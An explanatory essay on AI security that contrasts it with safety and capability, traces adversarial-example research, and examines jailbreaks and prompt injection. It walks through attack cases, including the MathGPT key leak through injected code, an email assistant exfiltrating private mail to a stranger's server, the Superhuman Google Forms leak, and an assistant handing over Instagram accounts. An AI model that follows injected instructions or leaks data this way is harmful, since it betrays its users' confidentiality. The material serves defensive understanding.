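# What counts as AI security: prompt injection, jailbreaks and the line between attacks and ordinary failures

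## Safety, security and capability

AI security is the study and practice of protecting AI systems from attackers. Many researchers now use the term more narrowly, to mean how well a language model, or a product built on one, withstands deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They mainly have two methods of attack in mind. In prompt injection, an attacker gets untrusted text into a model's input, and the model follows it as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In this usage, a false statement, a biased judgement or a wrong sum that nobody provoked is a matter of AI safety or capability. Laws, standards and AI companies often define these categories differently.

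### Language models and the text they act on

A language model is a program that continues text. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts in training until the model is good at predicting the next word in books, articles and web pages. Eric Rescorla's draft introduction for non-specialists, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), gives the example of "four score and seven", where the most likely next word is "years". A second, much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, turns this predictor into one that answers questions. The developer trains it on example conversations, or has people or other models grade its answers.

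Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse certain requests, and many add separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Without such measures, a model trained on a large share of the internet will attempt whatever the user requests, and it can write a fraudulent email as readily as a thank-you note. Training shapes behaviour through examples, and neither it nor the filters work like rules in ordinary software, where a programmer writes out what the program must do. Rescorla explains that even the designers cannot reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, including one that closely resembles the training examples. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different occasions.

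At any given moment, the model works from one stretch of text, called the context. It holds the user's message, the earlier conversation and any documents or web pages that the user or the software has supplied. It usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer. A shop, for example, might use the system prompt to confine the model to questions about its goods. Markers separate these parts, but the model processes them as a single stream. Rescorla traces prompt injection to this design, in which the markers do not reliably keep instructions apart from material that the model should only read.

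An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send email, run code or change files. A wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. When the task needs a tool, the model produces structured text that names it. The wrapper detects this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. For example, an agent arranging a meeting with Alice and Bob would look up their free hours with one tool and create the invitation with another. Because the wrapper acts on the text the model produces, a bad output can delete someone's messages, even though the model itself only produces text.

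### The vocabulary of computer security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses the computer security terms asset, adversary and vulnerability to describe a security problem. The asset is whatever has value, such as the model's weights, the data, the machines or the job the system performs. The adversary is a person or group that sets out to steal, corrupt or disrupt the asset, and the vulnerability is a weakness that lets them do it. Engineers usually classify the possible damage as a loss of confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the data or the system's behaviour without permission) or availability (the system keeps working for the people who need it).

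A threat model states who the adversary is, what they want, and what they can see and change. Calling a system "secure" means little without one, since a chatbot that holds up against strangers on the web may be defenceless against an employee who can edit its system prompt. The threat models of AI products tend to include many parties. Rescorla lists the company that supplies the model, the websites that supplied its training data, the customer, and outside documents and services. All of these may belong to different parties with reason to distrust one another, and misbehaviour by any of them can make the whole system misbehave. This is why the trust boundary matters. It is the line between inputs that a system may take orders from and inputs that it should only read. An email assistant, for example, may act on its owner's request but should only read the body of an incoming message.

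Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to explain why attacks need separate treatment from other failures. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), which is a short number she computes from the message using a public formula. Bob receives some message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with S. If noise has flipped some of the bits, the two numbers almost certainly differ. With a 32-bit checksum, Bob fails to detect a randomly garbled message about one time in four billion.

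An eavesdropper on the line, Eve, can replace *m* with a message of her own, compute its checksum with the same public formula, and send Bob both. His check always passes. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but without *k* she cannot produce the matching code.

The checksum still works as well against noise. But its failure rate of one in four billion is an average over random errors, and Eve can deliberately choose a message that passes. For the same reason, a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a system will behave under attack, whether that system is a language model or a telephone line.

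### The definition under examination

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early public competition in attacking language models, which collected more than 600,000 attack prompts. In a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, he explained AI security by listing what it covers: prompt injection, jailbreaking, indirect prompt injection and AI red teaming. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants the attack text, for example in a web page or email that the model will read. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does.

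The written version, Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, is a little more careful. It reports that people also use "AI security" to mean AI-assisted cyberattacks, the protection of hardware or the theft of model weights, then sets those meanings aside and keeps only adversarial robustness, the ability of a model or system to defend itself against attacks. It puts hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias and mathematical errors under safety or capabilities.

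The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate. If a tester tries a hundred attacks and one gets through, the rate is 1%. In the interview, Schulhoff warned against calling such a system 99% robust in practice, because any possible prompt might be an attack and there are far too many prompts to test. The attacker again has Eve's advantage, since a defence that stops 99% of a fixed list of prompts may fail against whatever the attacker thinks of next.

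Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, a criterion that can also classify attacks missing from a list. They define AI safety as not causing "unintended harmful outcomes" to people, institutions or the environment, even when the system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as remaining "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", with confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. For chatbots, they put hallucination and discriminatory or toxic output under safety, and prompt injection and jailbreaking under security, so up to this point they agree with Schulhoff.

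Lin and colleagues define security much more broadly, however, to include corrupting a model's training data, stealing the model, and working out whether a particular person's records were in the training set. All of these are intentional attacks, but none is a prompt injection or a jailbreak. The narrow definition is best read as their criterion with an added restriction, that the adversary aims to make the system misbehave, chiefly through what it reads. A wrong sum that hurts nobody fits neither of their two definitions, because it is neither an attack nor a harmful outcome, but it does fit Schulhoff's extra category, capabilities.

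Rescorla assigns misbehaviour on non-malicious input to safety and misbehaviour on malicious input to security, and calls this division "conventional (but not universal)". Like Lin and colleagues, Rescorla defines security broadly enough to include poisoned training data, and even a model provider that turns against its own customers.

Rescorla also concedes that the line can blur. A user may ask for something the designers meant to block without knowing that any limit exists. Or a user whose harmless request was refused may try again with a plea about losing their job, which has the form of a jailbreak even though the user only wants to get some work done. Rescorla adds that safety and security failures both come from the same basic unpredictability of AI systems. If that is right, the two categories do not correspond to different mechanisms inside the model. The distinction could still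 be useful. In the message example, Bob makes the same mistake in both cases by accepting a message that Alice did not send, but a checksum prevents that mistake only when the message was corrupted by accident, not when an attacker changed it.

### The MathGPT case

MathGPT was a public website that answered mathematical questions in ordinary English, using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was poor at exact calculation but did better when it could write a program to do it. The site therefore had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code, ran the code, and showed the visitor both the code and the answer. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, records how Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp broke into the site on 28 January 2023.

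Stumpp had read up on typical attack prompts and, after trying some questions, suspected that the site was running whatever GPT-3 wrote. To check, Stumpp typed a harmless instruction to ignore the text above and print "Hello World", and the site did so, confirming the suspicion. Stumpp then asked for code to display all environment variables, the settings that a server holds for its programs. These included the site's secret key for GPT-3, which lets a program use the model. When Stumpp told the model to "compute forever", GPT-3 wrote an endless loop, and the site hung until its server restarted. Stumpp reported all this to the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the software platform the site used, and they filtered some prompts and replaced the key. In a news release about the catalogue, MITRE (2023) noted that a malicious person could have used the key to run up charges on MathGPT's account.

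The site could also fail its visitors in other ways. If someone asks for the product of two long numbers and gets the wrong answer, that is a capability problem, the same kind that made it worthwhile to have GPT-3 write code. Such errors were largely a problem of that time, and Rescorla counts proving new theorems among the things that models can now do. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a child of a certain weight and trusts an answer that is ten times the proper dose, that is a safety problem, because the child is in danger even though nobody has attacked anything. Lin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model's training data lead it to give false medical advice to a user who relies on it. The arithmetic error could be identical in both cases, so capability and safety overlap, and the second case counts as a safety problem because of the harm.

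The code GPT-3 wrote to reveal the secret key was correct Python and did exactly what the visitor wanted, but the visitor had no right to give that instruction. In computer security terms, the assets were the key, the money that could be spent with it and the running server, and the adversary was anyone with access to the text box. Confidentiality failed when the key appeared on the screen, and availability failed when the site hung. Even the "Hello World" output was a small failure of integrity, because the site's maker had set it up to do mathematics.

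The case counts as a security matter even though Stumpp reported the flaw instead of using the key. A threat model covers what a hostile visitor could do, and Stumpp established that by doing it. MITRE classes the case as an "exercise", which it distinguishes from an "incident", and the AI vulnerability database AVID (2023) files it under "Security". Schulhoff's account in the interview agrees with MITRE's on the essentials. The one difference is that in Schulhoff's account the site sent each question to GPT-3 twice, once for a direct answer and once for code, while MITRE mentions only the code.

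Schulhoff recommends running the model's code in a container separate from the application's server. A container without the key in it would have kept the key safe, which matters most. But Schulhoff's claim that this leaves prompt injection "completely solved" for a site like this is too strong, because visitors could still have made GPT-3 write any code they liked, and stopping an endless loop would also require a time limit. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted a few days after the break-in, Stumpp warned that a malicious user can run almost any code wherever an application directly executes part of GPT-3's response.

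A conventional security engineer could fairly call this the old mistake of running untrusted code where it can reach a secret. The prompt injection supplied the code, and the lack of isolation let that code read the secret. The attack also depended on the feature that made MathGPT better at math, which was running the code GPT-3 wrote. Without that step, the same prompts would only have displayed a few lines of Python.

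## From altered images to written attacks

Stumpp broke into MathGPT by typing ordinary English. By then, researchers had spent almost twenty years studying how people fool machine-learning systems. They mostly studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". The terms "adversarial" and "robustness" come from that work, as does the practice of reporting robustness as a percentage.

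### Spam filters

A linear spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is too high. Spammers can beat it by misspelling the words that count against them and adding words common in legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message would fool linear filters while leaving the text readable.

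Real spammers were doing much the same. In 2005 they began to put text inside attached pictures, where text-only filters could not detect it. Filter makers responded with lists of known spam pictures and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random visual noise to defeat that software, and filter makers turned to classifiers trained on how the pictures looked.

Attackers can also interfere earlier, while the filter is still learning. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes how Huang and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attack messages contained a whole dictionary of words. Training on these messages raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary, so the filter became more likely to block legitimate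 mail.

In their 2006 paper *Can machine learning be secure?*, Barreno and colleagues had already separated attacks during training, now called poisoning, from attacks on a finished model, now called evasion. Prompt injection and jailbreaks target a finished model, so the narrow definition of AI security corresponds roughly to evasion.

### Adversarial examples

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio and colleagues showed how to automate evasion. An attacker who knows how a classifier works can compute its gradient, which measures how much its score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The attacker then alters the input in the direction that changes the score fastest.

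At the end of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran a similar search on neural networks that recognise pictures. (Neural networks, which include language models, pass their input through many layers of weighted sums.) They started from a picture the network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a label they chose. In one set of examples, a network called AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a person could hardly see it.

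On handwritten digits, alterations with an average size of 0.058 made one small network misread every digit, while random noise almost twice as strong caused no errors. Some altered digits also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different examples. The weakness was therefore not limited to one training run, and an attacker who could not see inside a model might still attack it by building a substitute, finding alterations that fooled the substitute, and hoping they would fool the original model too.

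Szegedy and colleagues called their altered inputs "adversarial examples", although they were studying how neural networks generalise and their only "adversary" was a search procedure. Five years later, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) preferred to define adversarial examples as inputs "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The term has since been used both for the worst input that anyone can find and for an input from somebody who wants the system to fail. AI security in the narrow sense requires a hostile person, but worst-case inputs are much easier to study in a laboratory, and for several years most of the research was about them.

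### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

Developers normally judge a classifier by its average error on inputs like those it will meet in use. Write *θ* for the model's weights, *x* for an input and *y* for its correct label. The loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The ordinary risk is the average loss, written with an E for "expected value", over the distribution *D* that the inputs and labels come from:

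$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built an adversary into this formula. Let *S* be the set of changes *δ* that the adversary may make. For each input, the adversary picks the permitted change that makes the loss largest. The adversarial risk is the average of these worst losses:

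$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In most image research, *S* contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most a fixed amount *ε*. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and sets *ε* at 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. A classifier might have an ordinary risk of 5% and an adversarial risk of 60%. The adversarial risk can be so much higher because it uses the maximum loss over all permitted changes to a picture. One change that causes a wrong label is enough to count the picture as an error, even if billions of other permitted changes would leave the label correct.

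The set *S* is a small threat model because it specifies what the adversary can do. The maximum over *S* is hard to compute exactly, so testers run an attack and report the worst change it finds. The true adversarial risk may therefore be higher than reported.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how much the two risks can differ. Suppose it takes 1,000 numbers as input, gives each a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and assigns a positive label whenever the weighted sum is above zero. For one input, the sum is +2. An adversary may change each number by at most 0.03.

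The adversary lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.003, but all of them push the same way:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3

The score falls from +2 to −1, and the label flips.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides the direction of each change. The changes are just as large, but most of them cancel out. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of its typical size, is

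√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.095

Random changes would flip the label only if they added up to about 21 standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10^96. A tester who tried a billion random changes would find no failures and might call the classifier safe. An attacker who chooses the changes has the same advantage over random ones that Eve had over line noise in the checksum example.

The adversary's advantage over random changes grows with the number of input values. With *n* values and weights of size *m*, the adversary moves the score by *εmn*, while random changes move it by about *εm*√*n*. The ratio is √*n*, or about 32 in this example. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the ratio is about 390.

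*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed this explanation for neural networks in general. It argued that the networks are too linear, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. Others had suspected that the networks were too irregular. If the paper is right, an attacker needs only one step, which moves every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss. A survey called *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known result, a picture of a panda that the network labels a gibbon after this step.

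They also tested a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones. The permitted change was large, a quarter of the full range from white to black, but people can still read such digits easily.

### Training on the attacks

The obvious remedy is adversarial training. The developer runs an attack on a batch of training pictures to find a harmful change to each one, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly. The developer repeats this with the next batch, attacking the updated model. In the formula for adversarial risk, the attack approximates the maximum inside the brackets, and the training lowers the average outside them.

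By training on digits altered with the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained networks with random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 91%. This shows that not just any extra variety in the training pictures would have helped. The linear example suggests that noise doesn't help because random changes almost never come near the worst case.

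Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, which alters an image in many small steps and pulls it back within the permitted range whenever a step goes outside. Their best networks correctly labelled more than 89% of attacked digits and 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

By July 2026 the CIFAR-10 figure had risen to 75.28% of attacked pictures labelled correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports this result for the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. None of the 98 dated from after 2024. The leading model labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from comparing different network designs. On unaltered pictures, the 98 models averaged 12 percentage points below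 the best classifier, but 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

Perfect robustness on this test may be impossible. In a small experiment, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed attacked pictures to people, who agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time. In the other cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the label no longer fitted. The best models are therefore about 15 points below human performance and 25 points below a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance through larger models and more data alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

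Developers cannot use ordinary accuracy as a substitute for measuring robustness. In the supplement to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), two classifiers of larger photographs have almost the same ordinary accuracy, 75.3% and 75.0%, but score 38.8% and 53.6% under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes robustness as "orthogonal to performance", meaning that it measures a separate kind of progress. That may be a little strong, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

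Much newer systems also have this weakness. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures and gave them to ten commercial models that take images and text, including GPT-5.4. They tried to make the models respond as if the picture showed a different scene, and succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average.

### A shortage of real attackers

Research on altered images addressed a precise problem and grew quickly, with Biggio and Roli counting more than 150 papers in two years. It was much less clear who would carry out such an attack. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling case.

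The attackers they did find had more freedom. People who illegally stream a boxing match need to get past a copyright detector, but their viewers will put up with a picture that is cropped or filmed off a television screen. A thief with a stolen phone can hold up anything to the face-recognition camera. Spammers create their pictures from scratch, so the pictures don't have to resemble an original.

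Many papers justified their work with the example of an attacker who makes small marks on a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Storms also blow signs over, so a car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway. Its designers therefore gain little from a classifier that resists such marks, and they may be worse off if it recognises ordinary signs less well.

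The limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it can change many pixel values by more than *ε*. Researchers had trouble measuring robustness even within this limit. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later tests showed to be weaker than first reported. Some had detected altered pictures well until somebody designed an attack to evade the detector, as a real adversary would. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

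Businesses were not very worried either. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic".

Part of this criticism has a good reply. Enlarging the set *S* cannot lower the maximum in the formula, so a classifier that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who may make either tiny or large ones. A robust classifier must therefore resist small changes, though that is not enough. But the stop sign example is about the whole car, which can be safe with a fallible classifier if its other parts allow for mistakes.

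### The move to language models

With chatbots, the attackers became real. Someone who wants forbidden text can type anything, even if it looks suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues called this "unconstrained input", and researchers working on image defences had mostly ignored it.

Two papers from 2023 applied the older methods to language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked models trained to refuse harmful requests. The automated text attacks available then often failed, even when the researchers knew that a successful prompt existed. Models that also accepted pictures were much easier to attack. A picture slightly altered with the older methods could get them to write what they had been trained not to write.

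In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues then made an automated search work on text. They searched for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The strings were mostly gibberish, and those found using openly available models also worked on some commercial ones, much as the altered digits of 2013 had fooled networks other than their original target.

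What counts as a failure changed as attacks moved from images to text. A network that labels a panda a gibbon has misclassified the picture, but a language model that complies with a harmful request may interpret it correctly and answer it well. The answer is a failure only because the developer had prohibited it. MathGPT's code for printing the secret key was likewise correct. One could reasonably treat adversarial examples for image classifiers as an extreme kind of inaccuracy, but that is much less natural for a model that does exactly what an unauthorised person asks.

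The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later expanded its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to include written attacks. The 2019 draft covered classifiers and similar predictive systems. The January 2024 edition added a separate part on generative AI that included prompt injection, and the March 2025 edition extended that part.

### How many prompts there are

Schulhoff's remark that there are far too many prompts to test is easy to check. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context with room for 200,000 of them. These are round numbers, but realistic ones for a commercial model. Each of the 200,000 positions can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so the number of full-length prompts is

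(10^5)^200,000 = 10^1,000,000

That is a one followed by a million zeros. Shorter prompts add almost nothing to the total. Halving the context length would halve the number of digits, but nobody could test that many prompts either.

Nearly all of these prompts are nonsense, but even if only one in 10^100 were a working attack, the number of working attacks would have about 999,900 digits.

Nobody could try every permitted change to an image either, so the number of possible inputs does not by itself explain why language models are hard to defend. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each can move by up to eight steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, and there are up to 17^3,072 permitted changes. That number has about 3,780 digits.

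The image attacker does not need to try every combination, because the gradient shows which way to change the image. In the linear example, the adversary picked the worst of 2^1,000 combinations immediately from the signs of the weights. The defender can run the same search, which makes adversarial training possible. A prompt, however, consists of separate tokens with nothing halfway between one and another, so the gradient is a much poorer guide to which token to change.

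### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Carlini and three other researchers also argue in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that adversarial research on language models is not making any progress. They consider the image problem a toy problem that researchers largely failed to solve in a decade. They think the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work could also largely fail.

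An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image stays within a set limit and the model labels it wrongly. For a jailbreak, someone must first decide whether the answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people find this hard to judge, since someone without expert knowledge cannot easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Some successful jailbreaks are also trivial. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, this reveals no new weakness.

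There is also no obvious limit on what the attacker may do. Image researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change a picture, because the right answer depends on the picture. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, since the right answer is then "dog". But some text is off limits for a model whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model, which would have made the image problem meaningless, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

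These difficulties also affect defenses. Adversarial training is only as effective as the attacks used in it. For images, automated attacks found more damaging inputs than people could. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that people still beat automated methods, using role play, long conversations and social engineering. Developers therefore train mainly against attacks they already know, and nobody can calculate how well this protects against new ones. However, the main evidence that people are better attackers dates from 2024, and better automated attackers would weaken this part of the argument most.

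Attacks and defences are hard to evaluate. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score well because it blocks the answers the judge would have caught and misses the ones the judge also misses. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat earlier experiments.

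The argument also covers subjects outside the narrow definition of AI security, such as unlearning, the attempt to remove something from a trained model. Unlearning used to mean removing the influence of a particular training example, and exact methods for that exist. Now a developer may want to remove all knowledge of the Harry Potter books, which the model could also have picked up from reviews and encyclopedia articles, and it is hard even to define success.

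"Harder to define" fits jailbreaks much better than it fits prompt injection. An attacker who plants text in an email may want the victim's assistant to forward a document, and a tester can check whether it did. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of an injection is often clear and that testers can sometimes measure success directly. Difficulties remain, because the attacker can still write anything and a realistic test needs a working imitation of somebody's email, files and tools.

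Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to the real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues wanted. Researchers could invent toy problems for language models too, such as attacks limited to a fixed number of words, but they have mostly chosen not to. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a real product is useful even without exact definitions. They want each paper to state whether it aims at practical security or scientific understanding, and for understanding they recommend narrow, formal problems. They argue that if researchers cannot solve those, there is "little hope" for the broader ones.

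That last step holds only for making the model itself robust. An engineer can sometimes protect a system whose model is not robust, as a container would have protected MathGPT's key.

Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into several harmless questions. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden behaviour from the model's internal activity, but newer attacks defeated similar detectors for altered images.

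Companies often surround a model with filters and other safeguards to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they object that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated system whose workings are secret, so serious holes may stay undiscovered. This is a strong objection to secrecy, though a company could use several layers of defence and still let outside researchers examine them.

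The most direct challenge is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may generally be true of average cases, but reply that the worst case has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful text under some attack. The two risk formulas differ in the same way. Suppose an attacker once needed two attempts to break a model and now needs two thousand. The average attempt is now far less dangerous, but the maximum is unchanged because a working attack still exists.

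Most real attackers, however, have limited time and money, and neither formula includes how much of either it takes to find the attack. The newer model is much safer against someone who would give up after fifty attempts, but it may be no safer against a determined group with automated tools. The claim that the field is making no progress is fair if progress means removing the worst case, but it leaves out the benefit of making attackers spend a thousand times as much time and money.

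## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in untrusted text as if they came from someone authorized to give them. This is the clearest example of a security failure in the narrow sense. The attacker is often a third party, while the user and the developer both want the system to work as intended, and without the attacker there would be no failure. It is also usually clear whether the attack worked.

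### An email assistant

Alice asks her email assistant to summarise her new messages. The assistant is an agent with tools for reading her mailbox and opening web addresses. One message, from a stranger, looks like an ordinary enquiry but also contains an instruction for the assistant to put some of Alice's private data into a web address on the stranger's server and open that address.

1. The model calls the mailbox tool, and the wrapper program adds the new messages to the context.
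2. The context now holds the developer's system prompt, Alice's request and the stranger's instruction. Markers label the messages as output from a tool, but the model processes everything as one stream of text.
3. The model follows the stranger's instruction and produces a call to the web tool, with the private data in the address. The call has the same format as one that Alice wanted, so the wrapper runs it.
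4. The stranger's server logs the address, and the stranger reads the data from the log. Alice may still receive a perfectly good summary.

The asset is Alice's private mail, and the damage is a loss of confidentiality. The adversary is the stranger, who can email her and read the server's log but cannot open her mailbox or change the assistant's software. The vulnerability is that the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read, in a system that gives it both private data and a way to send data out. The broken trust boundary is between Alice's request and the body of the stranger's message.

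The security company PromptArmor found this flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that when a user asked only for a summary of recent mail, the assistant sent sensitive emails to the attacker without the user noticing. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traced the leak to a rule that let the program load pictures only from approved sites. One of these was docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form there stores data that arrives as part of a web address, so by requesting a "picture" the assistant filled in the attacker's form with the contents of dozens of emails. Superhuman quickly fixed the flaw. PromptArmor's *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data* describes a similar attack on OpenAI's Codex, which OpenAI has also fixed.

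Attackers have started to use the method too. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000 of them. The paper also cites a Google measurement showing that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### The analogy with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 had to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 did so, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later Willison (2022) called this a security exploit in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection.

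SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up users by name, and its program builds each command by inserting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then add a command to delete the whole table. The database runs both commands. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends a command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats everything the visitor typed as part of the name.

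Developers were building products on GPT-3 in the same careless way, writing an instruction and attaching the customer's text to the end. Willison hoped for "parameterised prompts" that would keep the two apart. One version of GPT-3 already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections in the input still worked. In April 2023 he added that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build with the existing design of language models.

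In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warned that comparing the two leads experienced security engineers to expect the wrong kind of remedy. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

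The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In his 2025 talk *The Lethal Trifecta*, Willison still blamed the flaw on "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input". The analogy explains how developers create the flaw, but it doesn't show them how to fix it, a limit he had already conceded in 2023.

### Third parties and the confused deputy

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person using the model. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user, and demonstrated it against products already in use. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) summarises several of their methods, which need little skill or knowledge. An attacker can hide text in a web page and wait for a model to retrieve it, send the text in an email that a model will process automatically, or trick users into pasting it in themselves.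 Making a translation program print a taunt mainly embarrasses its developer, but indirect injection could let an attacker use people's own assistants to harm them.

Prompt injection is a form of an older computer security problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. The stranger cannot read Alice's mailbox directly but can exploit her assistant's access to it. David C thinks this is a better comparison than SQL injection, except that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose permission each request relies on. A language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that it will sometimes be fooled and limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too high, they may have to use something other than a language model.

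David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Alice would not let a stranger read her mailbox and open web addresses, so her assistant should not be able to do both after reading a stranger's message.

A deputy can also misuse its authority without any injection. In 2026 hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link them to a new email address. Willison commented that this hardly counted as a prompt injection. The hackers made their request openly and didn't have to override any instructions, because Meta had let the assistant hand over accounts without adequately checking who was asking.

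### Two tests for an injection

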